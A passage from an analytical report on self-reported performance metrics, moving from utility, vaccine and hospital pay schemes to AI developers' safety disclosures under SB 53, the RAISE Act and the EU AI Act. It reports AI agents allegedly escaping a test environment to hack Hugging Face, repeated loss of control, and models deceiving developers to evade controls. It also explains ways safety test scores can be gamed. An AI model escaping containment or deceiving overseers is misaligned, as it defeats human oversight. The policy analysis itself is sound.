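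The advocate and a consumer group, The Utility Reform Network, won a rehearing in 2015, and the utilities then settled one by one. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Settlement Agreement* (2016) covers Pacific Gas and Electric, and another decision with the same title covers Edison. The *Decision Adopting Settlement Agreements for San Diego Gas & Electric Company* (2017) covers the other two utilities.

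| | Awarded | Refund the consumer groups sought | Refund agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric | $104.1 million | $104.1 million | $29.1 million |
| Southern California Edison | $74.4 million | $39.9 million | $13.5 million |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | $16.2 million | $13.6 million | $3.7 million |
| Southern California Gas | $17.2 million | $12.4 million | $3.7 million |
| Total | $211.9 million | $170.0 million | $50.0 million |

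The utilities therefore kept about $162 million, and the dispute ended more than eight years after the programmes did.

Customers still benefited from the scheme. Chandrashekeran, Zuckerman and Deason (2015) note in *Raising the stakes for energy efficiency* that it has been credited with substantial cost-effective savings. The evaluation put the programmes' benefits at $2,886 million and their costs, including customers' own spending, at $2,534 million, which leaves a net benefit of $352 million. The original $211.9 million award equals 60 per cent of that net benefit, although the nominal share was 7 per cent. If customers' own spending is left out of the costs, the award equals about 20 per cent of the net benefit.

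The evaluation may also have been too harsh. It excluded long-term effects on the market. For example, a subsidy that persuades shops to stock efficient bulbs can lead people to buy them later without a subsidy. An evaluator may class those buyers as free-riders, although an earlier programme contributed to their decision to buy. The utilities disputed many of the evaluators' methods, and the draft reports drew about 1,700 comments. The commission's staff recommended considering a way to separate the utilities' earnings from the measurement of savings, because the link discouraged people from using the findings.

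### Gavi's payments for vaccinated children

A vaccination is much easier to count than an energy saving. From 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating with three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments took these numbers from their own health records.

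*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared those numbers with household surveys, which ask families about their children's vaccinations. Up to 2006, the 51 countries in the scheme had reported vaccinating 13.9 million additional children. The estimate from the surveys was 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, but would have owed about $150 million on the survey figures. It ended up paying roughly $39 for each additional child, which may still be good value, but the countries that exaggerated most received the most money per additional child actually vaccinated.

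The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a press release on the study, says that six countries overstated their increase in coverage fourfold, ten by more than double and 23 by less than double, while eight understated it. Official coverage in Niger and Mali was close to 100 per cent, compared with near 50 per cent in surveys.

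Gavi paid for increases in coverage, so a country could overstate its coverage by the same amount every year without being overpaid. For example, a country with a million infants might vaccinate 60 per cent of them and report 75 per cent. If true coverage rises to 65 per cent and the country reports 80, it gets the correct $1 million for 50,000 additional children. If it reports 85 instead, it gets $2 million. Overpayment therefore depends on whether the gap between reports and surveys grew when the money arrived. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing countries before and after they joined, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them. The gap grew significantly with Gavi's payments.

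Gavi replied in *GAVI's response to Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation report* that surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because they depend on mothers remembering every dose. Surveys do have large errors. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two for Pakistan in 2012 that found coverage of 65 and 81 per cent. The survey with the lower figure relied on the family's word alone for about half the children it counted as vaccinated. But mothers' memories presumably did not get worse when a country joined Gavi's scheme, so forgetfulness does not easily explain why the gap widened.

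Gavi had also chosen official records deliberately, because it needed timely figures and wanted to strengthen governments' own data systems rather than build a parallel one. The need for timely figures makes it difficult to pay on surveys alone. If a survey reaches 1,000 children and finds 70 per cent coverage, its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, and the difference between two such surveys has a standard error of about 2 points. A yearly increase of 2 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Surveys would work better for checking several years of reports at once and reclaiming any overpayment.

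Nobody has shown how much of the overcounting was deliberate. Gavi stressed that the study had found no misuse of funds, though it suspended further payments while experts reviewed the data. Stephen Lim mentioned incomplete records in health centres and pressure on staff to meet their supervisors' targets. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) distinguishes governments that misreport to donors from governments that are themselves misled by front-line staff. It gives the vaccination payments as an example of the first and primary schools in Africa as an example of the second. Official enrolment figures exceeded survey figures by about 2.4 percentage points before countries abolished school fees and began paying schools per pupil, and the gap then grew by roughly 10 points. Fining the finance ministry would do little to stop head teachers from overreporting enrolment.

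The surveys corrected the count of vaccinated children, but they do not show how many of the 7.4 million were vaccinated because of Gavi's money. Worldwide, survey-based coverage rose from 65 per cent in 1990 to 70 per cent in 2000 and 74 per cent in 2006. At the pace of the 1990s, it would have reached 73 per cent by 2006 anyway. These estimates are too uncertain and too global to support a firm conclusion about Gavi, and its own independent evaluation in 2007 found that the scheme had helped to raise vaccination rates.

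### England's "troubled families"

England's Troubled Families programme had the opposite problem, because most of its claims could have been accurate and still of very little value. From 2012, the government paid councils up to £4,000 for each family they helped with problems such as truancy, crime and unemployment. Councils received part of the money in advance and the rest when they reported a result. One kind of result required better school attendance and less crime and antisocial behaviour, and another required an adult to leave benefits and stay in work. Councils identified the families and used their own and other public records to check the results. In 2015 the government announced that councils had "turned around" 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 99 per cent.

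Families usually enter such a programme at a bad time, which often passes. Suppose certain children miss too much school in one year out of three, at random, and a council selects 100 families whose children did so last year. About 67 of them will meet the attendance target this year without any help, and an auditor who checks the school registers will confirm all 67.

The national evaluation therefore compared participants with families who had similar problems but had not been through the programme. Day, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, found no consistent evidence of a significant effect on employment, benefit claims, school attendance or child welfare. The programme may still have had an effect, because the evaluators had usable records from only some of the councils and followed families for a fairly short time. A government evaluation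 of the programme's next phase, published in 2019, found that fewer children went into care than in a comparison group. But the 99 per cent success rate did not show how large the effect was, and the government had paid as if it did.

It would be hard to pay each council for its own effect. If a council helps 200 families and 75 per cent of them improve, compared with 67 per cent of 200 similar families it did not help, the difference is 8 points with a standard error of about 4.5. A council could gain or lose most of its payment by luck. Across 100 councils the standard error falls to about half a point, so the government could judge whether the programme works but not which councils deserve the money.

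### Infections that patients bring with them

In October 2008, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, stopped paying hospitals extra for treating certain conditions that patients had acquired there, including some infections from catheters. It still paid extra if the patient had arrived with the condition. Hospitals record on each bill whether a condition was present on admission, so their own records determine whether they are paid extra.

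In a hypothetical example, a hospital is paid $10,000 for an operation, or $18,000 if the patient arrived with an infection. If the patient catches the infection on the ward, the hospital still gets only $10,000. Recording that infection as present on admission earns the hospital an extra $8,000 and makes its infection record look better. This is reclassification, and it is also falsification if the person entering the code knows it is wrong. Sometimes nobody knows when the infection began, because nobody tested the patient on arrival.

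In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati (2019) looked for miscoded infections without knowing which individual claims were wrong. They compared states with stricter and weaker rules on reporting adverse events such as hospital infections. Where the rules were weaker, hospitals reported fewer infections acquired on their wards and more infections present on admission. Better hygiene could explain fewer infections on the wards, but it would not obviously explain why more patients arrived infected. After adjusting for other differences between the states, the researchers estimated that 18.5 per cent of some 60,000 yearly claims for infections present on admission were really for infections caught in hospital, at a cost to Medicare of about $200 million. They describe the estimate as conservative and accept that some of the miscoding may have been unintentional.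 The estimate also assumes that the strictness of state rules affected the codes and not the patients' health on arrival.

A random audit of medical charts could catch many of these errors, though a chart with no test from the day of admission won't show whether the patient already had the infection. Nor would an audit show whether the policy had prevented any infections. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) examined that question using infection rates from 398 hospitals, which infection-control staff had collected for public-health monitoring, separately from the bills. Bloodstream infections from catheters fell after the policy began, but at about the same rate as before. Medicare could easily have mistaken the continuing decline for a result of its policy.

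### When payment did improve results, and what checking costs

Trials of performance-based financing, in which a government or donor pays clinics for each service they provide, give better evidence that such payments can work. *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda of payment to primary health-care providers for performance* (Basinga, Gertler and colleagues, 2011) compared 166 health facilities, some of which joined the national scheme about two years before the others. Those that joined later received a similar amount of extra money with no conditions while they waited. The researchers interviewed households instead of relying on the clinics' registers. Births in health facilities were 23 per cent higher where pay depended on performance, and check-ups for children under two were 56 per cent higher. The shares of children who were fully vaccinated and of women who completed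 four prenatal visits did not improve.

Performance pay also gives clinics more money, so trials need to compare it with unconditional funding to isolate the effect of the conditions. A World Bank review by de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues (2022), *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, found that performance pay in several countries improved services compared with doing nothing, but often did little better than giving clinics the same money without conditions. Rwanda's results show that performance pay can have an effect beyond that of the extra money, but the other trials are a reason not to expect this everywhere.

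These schemes usually check clinics far more closely than Gavi checked governments. Inspectors visit every month or quarter to recount the entries in the registers. Someone then takes a sample of names and tries to find the patients at home to check that they exist and received the treatment.

Checking takes up a larger share of a small clinic's bonuses, because an inspector's journey costs the same whether the register has 50 entries or 5,000. Suppose that each year an inspector makes four visits at $150 each and traces 40 patients at $10 each. Checking then costs $1,000 a year, which is 10 per cent of the bonuses of a clinic that earns $10,000 but half of those of one that earns $2,000. Visiting a random quarter of the small clinics would cut the average cost to 12.5 per cent of their bonuses, but the penalty for a false entry would have to rise to make up for the lower chance of detection.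 Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman (2019) tested ways of choosing which of 140 Zambian clinics to check, and found that a statistical model trained on earlier checks identified over-reporting better than random sampling did. A payer would still need some random visits, or clinics could learn which false entries the model tends to miss.

California's evaluation cost $97 million, which was less than 5 per cent of what the utilities spent on their programmes but 46 per cent of the bonuses it was meant to determine. Part of that money also went towards planning later programmes, so the bonus scheme shouldn't be charged for all of it. Even so, estimating what would have happened without a programme is likely to cost more than recounting a register, and the answer is easier to dispute.

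### What each side can take from these schemes

Audits could have caught much of the overpayment, because it came from numbers that someone could have checked. The surveys suggest that almost half of Gavi's payments were for additional vaccinations that never happened, and field checks in California found that many devices saved less than the utilities had claimed. Recovering money for such errors does not require proof that anyone lied. But audits would have confirmed most of the English councils' success rate if their records were in order, and heavier fines would only have made the records more reliable.

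There is a good case for tying little money to self-measured results where people often succeed without help. Paying for success there encourages the measured party to choose people who will succeed anyway, and the Troubled Families results give no sign that the government got much in return. Rwanda's experience is evidence against limiting such payments everywhere, because removing the link between pay and performance there would probably have meant fewer births in clinics, even with the same total budget.

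Gavi offers the strongest support for using an outside measurer, because household surveys there revealed errors that did not show up in official reports. In Medicare's case, researchers found signs of miscoding in the hospitals' own bills, but they needed separately collected infection data to show that infections were falling no faster than before the policy. California is more awkward for supporters of outside measurement. The payer commissioned an outside estimate, decided that basing the bonus on all of it was unfair, and paid mainly on the old assumptions. An outside measurer can count bulbs without much argument, but utilities with about $300 million at stake between them will argue for years over an estimate of what customers would have bought otherwise.

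A payer can avoid some of that argument by paying for verified results and using the outside estimate only to set the price. If a result the programme caused is worth $1,000, and an evaluation of the last round finds that the programme caused 40 per cent of successes, the payer offers $400 for each verified success in the next round. The measured party knows the price in advance, which meets California's objection about fairness, and the evaluation needs to be accurate only on average. The party can still earn more by picking people who need little help, which would make the 40 per cent figure out of date by the time the payer uses it.

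## What AI developers must report about safety and what money depends on it

AI developers also publish numbers about themselves that outsiders find hard to check. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring the largest developers to report on the dangers of their models, but none bases fines on the results. A developer risks a fine for failing to report or reporting falsely and, in California and New York, for breaking its own published safety rules.

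### What developers measure

A safety metric is a number a developer reports about a model's dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour, safeguards or incidents. Developers usually publish these numbers in a system card, a document released with a new model. The system card for a model from Tarnbrook, a fictional developer, might contain these four metrics.

| Kind of metric | What Tarnbrook does | Result |
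|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Gives the model 50 hacking tasks | The model completes 32 (64%) |
| Harmful answers | Sends 5,000 requests for harmful help | The model complies with 15 (0.3%) |
| Safeguards | Asks 20 testers to spend a week trying to get round the model's restrictions | Two succeed |
| Incidents | Counts the times in three months that the model acted against instructions | Four |

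Tarnbrook chooses the tasks, requests and testers, and decides what counts as an incident and how many tries the model gets. A model with a 20 per cent chance of completing a task on each try has a 67 per cent chance of completing it at least once in five tries. A developer can therefore allow one try to make its model look harmless, or five to advertise its skill.

A regulator can eventually compare an electricity company's figures with how often customers lost power, but it can't check the results of an AI developer's hacking test this way because the outcome it cares about is a disaster that may never happen.

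### The reporting duties

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shares most of its wording with the New York law, as set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

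Under both laws, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. This means the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. California only requires the developer to tell the state about the other schedule, but New York has to agree to it.

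Neither law specifies which tests to run or what results are acceptable. Because both concern catastrophic risk, they leave out much of what a system card covers. Tarnbrook would normally have to report how well its model can hack, but not how often it gives bad medical advice.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model files or loss of control of a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

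Tarnbrook may not have to report any of its four incidents if they hurt nobody. While the bill was under discussion, the California Legislature narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Individual reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish only anonymous, combined information about them, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

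The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it.

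### What triggers a penalty

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad test score | No | No | Not by itself |
| Missing report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False statement | Yes, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Yes, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Yes, if intentional or negligent |
| Breach of the developer's own framework | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
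| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Tarnbrook could therefore owe nothing after truthfully reporting that its model completes 64 per cent of the hacking tasks. A bad result might lead to a fine only in the EU, and only indirectly. If the Commission's own evaluation raises serious concerns about a model, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Any such fine would depend mainly on the Commission's measurement rather than Tarnbrook's.

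In California and New York, only large developers face the penalties in the table, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect them. New York can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register, and it divides the cost of running the scheme among large developers. Those charges do not depend on safety results either.

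The exception for statements made in good faith protects a developer whose honest test gives a wrong result, and it may also protect one that tests badly. If Tarnbrook gives its model one try at each task, reports a low score and explains how it ran the test, everything in its report may be true. The false-statement rule is therefore better suited to catching a developer that falsifies a result than one that chooses a test method that gives a favorable one.

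### When developers write their own thresholds

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the framework to describe the thresholds a developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses those thresholds, so it largely decides what would count as a breach.

Suppose Tarnbrook promises in its framework to add extra safeguards before releasing any model that completes at least 60 per cent of the hacking tasks, and its new model completes 64 per cent. If the company releases the model without those safeguards, it breaks its framework and may have to pay a penalty. But it could instead raise the threshold to 70 per cent, because both laws allow a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rival that had set its threshold at 80 per cent could release an equally capable model without the extra safeguards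 or any change to its framework.

A developer is easier to penalize for breaking its safety rules if it has described them precisely, which gives it a reason to promise little or to be vague. If Tarnbrook had written only that it would add safeguards "where appropriate", an attorney general would find it hard to prove a breach.

None of the earlier utility schemes gave the measured company this much discretion. Southern California Edison, for example, could not lower its own satisfaction target. If it could have, its planners would have had less reason to scramble telephone numbers.

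A threshold can still give a company an incentive to manipulate its test score. At 58 per cent, Tarnbrook can release its model immediately, but at 62 per cent it must first spend money and time on safeguards. The threshold therefore works like a step formula. The company can avoid the expense and delay by manipulating the score, breaking the rule or moving the threshold. The laws penalize a false score and a broken rule, but they let the company move the threshold if it explains why.

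Having to justify their choices publicly restrains developers somewhat, because customers, journalists and officials can compare the justification with what rivals promise. New York also requires the framework to be detailed, while California requires only that it describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. But the department's power to add reporting requirements does not clearly extend to setting the thresholds.

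There are good reasons to let developers set the thresholds, at least for now. Nobody knows which score on a hacking test would mean that a disaster is likely, and a number written into law could soon be out of date. Fining developers for high scores would also encourage them to run easier tests, so the state would learn less about their models. The two state laws require publication, as people who want little money tied to such numbers recommend, and penalize false reports, as supporters of audits recommend. Neither law includes a threshold chosen by someone other than the developer.

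### Whether the penalties are large enough

Suppose the safeguards would delay Tarnbrook's release by two months and cost it $40 million. The company could avoid the delay by reporting 58 per cent instead of 64.

The honest-reporting condition for utilities assumed that a firm caught lying would repay its gain and also pay a fine. The penalty clauses in the two state laws provide for a fine but not for repayment. Tarnbrook would therefore keep the $40 million even if someone exposed it, and honesty would pay only if

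*pF* ≥ *G*,

With a fine (*F*) of $1 million and a gain (*G*) of $40 million, this is impossible even if detection is certain (*p* = 1). If an attorney general proved three violations, such as a false statement, a breach of the framework and a report that omits required information, the fines could reach $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, which is still far less than the gain.

California cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. New York also cut its maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Before the change, a developer could have paid up to $10 million for its first violation and $30 million for any after that. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

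The maximum European fine rises with a developer's turnover above €500 million, the point at which 3 per cent of turnover equals the fixed €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it expected the full fine and stood to gain €40 million from a false report, a detection chance of about 7 per cent would be enough to make honest reporting more profitable. However, the Commission might impose much less than the maximum, and it would have to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

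California also tries to raise the chance of detection. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them monthly on what has happened since. Edison's case suggests that such reports matter, because two anonymous letters exposed its false figures. But lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, and even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would not outweigh a $40 million gain.

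The calculation leaves out lost customers, bad publicity and penalties under other laws. SB 53 expressly adds to a developer's other legal duties, so a state can seek larger sums under those laws.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack in July. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control but failed to follow its own policies.

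Those allegations resemble two of the triggers in SB 53, a misleading statement and a breach of the developer's own rules, but the state wants more than a fixed fine. The attorney general has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

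SB 53's penalty clause does not make a firm repay what it gained by misreporting, but an order to give up profits would. If Tarnbrook had to surrender its $40 million as well as pay a $1 million fine, honesty could be the more profitable choice. The chance of detection would still have to exceed about 98 per cent (40/41), because getting caught would leave the firm only $1 million worse off than reporting honestly.

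The complaint also shows how much an incident count depends on the definition. It says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of these may not have been "critical safety incidents" under SB 53, because losing control of a model counts only if the loss of control injures or kills someone or the incident meets another part of the definition. The attorney general subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

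### The position in December 2026

New York was still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act at the start of December. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November. A week later, its attorney general announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the law and has encouraged AI employees to report wrongdoing, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires independent audits.

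Congress could still override these state duties. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that it had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December. The federal government's attempts to override state AI laws over the previous year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would stop states from adding new duties on risk reporting, audits and incidents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that one of its sponsors was rewriting it to override only less strict state laws.

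### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Contracts can make far more money depend on a developer's judgement of its own AI than these laws do. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft did so for several years, although it concerned what the AI could do, not whether it was safe.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology commercially. Those rights would end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the clause from 2019 to 2026 and points out that an agreement depending on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete than the charter's definition.

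OpenAI would be the one to declare AGI and stood to gain from doing so early, so it had reason to make its systems look stronger. Tarnbrook had the opposite incentive, because a developer reporting on dangerous abilities has reason to make its model look weaker.

The companies later seem to have adopted a financial definition. According to Willison's second-hand account, The Information reported in December 2024 that an undisclosed 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, because accountants already audit them. But the reported definition required only the ability to generate those profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, since a company might earn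 $100 billion from fairly modest systems that many people use.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and they reduced what depended on the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The companies would continue to share revenue until the panel verified AGI.

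A panel could protect Microsoft from a premature declaration, but the announcement did not specify who would choose its members, who would pay them or what evidence they would see. If the members had relied on OpenAI's own tests, they would have been much like an auditor who reads only the electricity company's outage log.

The panel arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. In April they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

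Suppose OpenAI would otherwise owe Microsoft $4 billion a year. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have saved about $4 billion for each year sooner that its declaration was verified. Under the April terms, a declaration saves it nothing, so it no longer has that reason to exaggerate.

The new payment terms replace a milestone that one side declares with a date that both sides can check, as people who want little money tied to self-measured numbers would recommend. This does not prove that the companies changed the terms because AGI was hard to verify. The April agreement also ended Microsoft's exclusive licence and Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, so the new payment terms may have been part of a wider bargain.

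### Paying for AI by the result

A company can also sell an AI service under a performance-based contract, in which the buyer pays for each task the system completes. Self-measurement becomes a problem if the seller's software determines which tasks count as complete.

For example, a shop might pay $1 for each customer question that an AI assistant settles. In one month the assistant handles 10,000 conversations. In 4,000 the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 3,000 the customer asks for a person, and in 3,000 the customer stops replying. If the seller counts silence as success, the bill is $7,000. If 1,200 of the silent customers gave up, the shop has paid $1,200 for failures. The seller could raise the bill further by making it harder to reach a person, since more customers would then stop replying.

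The shop is in a better position than a state regulator because it has its own records. It can check how many silent customers phoned the next day, or ask a random sample of them whether they got an answer. If 60 per cent of the sample got one, the shop and the seller could agree on 60 cents for each silent conversation. Counting only confirmed answers would be simpler, but the seller would earn nothing for satisfied customers who left without replying.

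Payment of this kind rewards useful work, which is different from safe behaviour. An assistant that approved every refund would settle most complaints, and the shop would pay for each one.

Safety results could also affect a manager's bonus or a developer's insurance premium. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not specifically require developers to disclose such arrangements, though a company could mention them in the internal governance section of its framework. As with Edison's internal bonuses, a state that knows only about its own fines could miss the main reason someone at an AI company left out a test.

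## How reliable AI developers' own safety numbers are

The best direct check on AI developers' scores tested scientific knowledge, not safety. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, and compared its results with the developers' published scores.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
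|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

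Epoch compared scores reported for AI developers' models with its own. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's. The average difference for the seven was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could easily explain it. No individual difference was statistically significant either, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

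The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations but could miss small ones. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the gap between a model's published score and Epoch's has to be about 5 points to be statistically significant. Epoch also checked only one model per developer, on one benchmark, and a flaw in its method could hide a gap.

### Why private tests may be less accurate

Anyone who can use a model can run the public benchmark GPQA Diamond on it, so a developer that added ten points to its score would expect someone to notice. Even a little embarrassment might be enough to keep the developer honest. It has much less to fear if it misreports a private test, which outsiders can't rerun.

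Developers have good reasons to keep safety tests private. Published tasks can end up in a model's training data, and a test about weapons might help someone build a weapon. To measure what a model could do if misused, outside testers also often need a version without the usual restrictions, which only the developer can supply.

Developers want high scores on a science test, but Tarnbrook, the fictional developer, may want a low score on its 50-task hacking test. It can lower the score by allowing the model only one try, giving it poor tools or writing vague instructions. An outsider who repeated the test in exactly the same way would get the same low score and might wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

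Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, said the original rules put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous abilities in question. Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. In February 2026 the company dropped its core commitment to pause, which presumably reduced the pressure but also removed a safeguard.

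A developer can also publish an unfavourable number and avoid its consequences. According to Gallagher, who writes about the findings of The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit did not apply to such a model. Gallagher also reports a score of 49 per cent for a later xAI model but calls it an honesty rate, so it is unclear whether that model was just within the limit. Even if it was, one score near a threshold would be little evidence of manipulation, whereas English ambulance services recorded a cluster of response times at the limit.

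Sometimes a developer's safety number is accurate but was measured on a different model. Google updated a version of Gemini 3 in February 2026, and its score on a reasoning benchmark rose to 84.6 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new safety evaluations, Google first replied that the earlier model's evaluations applied, then later said it had done additional ones. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on an entirely new model, but Google did not confirm this.

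Outside reviewers have graded developers' safety practices, which is easier than checking their numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on risk assessment, and none scored above a C+. It also found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits. The reviewers worked from public documents and companies' survey answers, so the grades don't show whether a developer's figures are accurate.

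### Choosing the best run

A developer can report a misleading score even when every run of its test is genuine. Suppose a model's true score is 60 per cent, and each run gives a result with a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and the runs are independent, the highest of five runs is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true score:

1.16 × 2.5 = 2.9 points.

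A developer that reports only its best run will report about 62.9 per cent on average. Choosing the best of ten would add about 3.8 points. For a dangerous ability, the developer could instead report the lowest of five runs, about 57.1 per cent on average.

This matters most near a threshold. Suppose Tarnbrook must add safeguards if its model scores 60 per cent or more, and the model's true score is 62. One run has about a 21 per cent chance of falling below 60. If Tarnbrook does five runs and selects which one to count, the chance that at least one falls below 60 is about 70 per cent.

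The calculation exaggerates the gain if part of the 2.5 points comes from the choice of questions, because repeated runs on the same questions would then vary by less than that. If those runs typically differ from their average by 1 point, choosing the best of five adds about 1.2 points. Epoch looked for signs of a different trick, in which a developer has the model answer each question many times and reports the majority answer, and found none. But its comparison would usually miss a gain of 2.9 points in any single model.

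Reporting only the best of several runs can't explain every large improvement. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, up from 24.7 per cent for Fable 5, with a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. If the standard error were 4 points, choosing the best of five runs would add about 4.7 points, far less than the reported increase of 27.9.

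### What no failures can prove

Developers may also report that a model never failed a safety test, which sounds more reassuring than it is. Suppose Tarnbrook sends its model 1,000 independent requests for harmful help, and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

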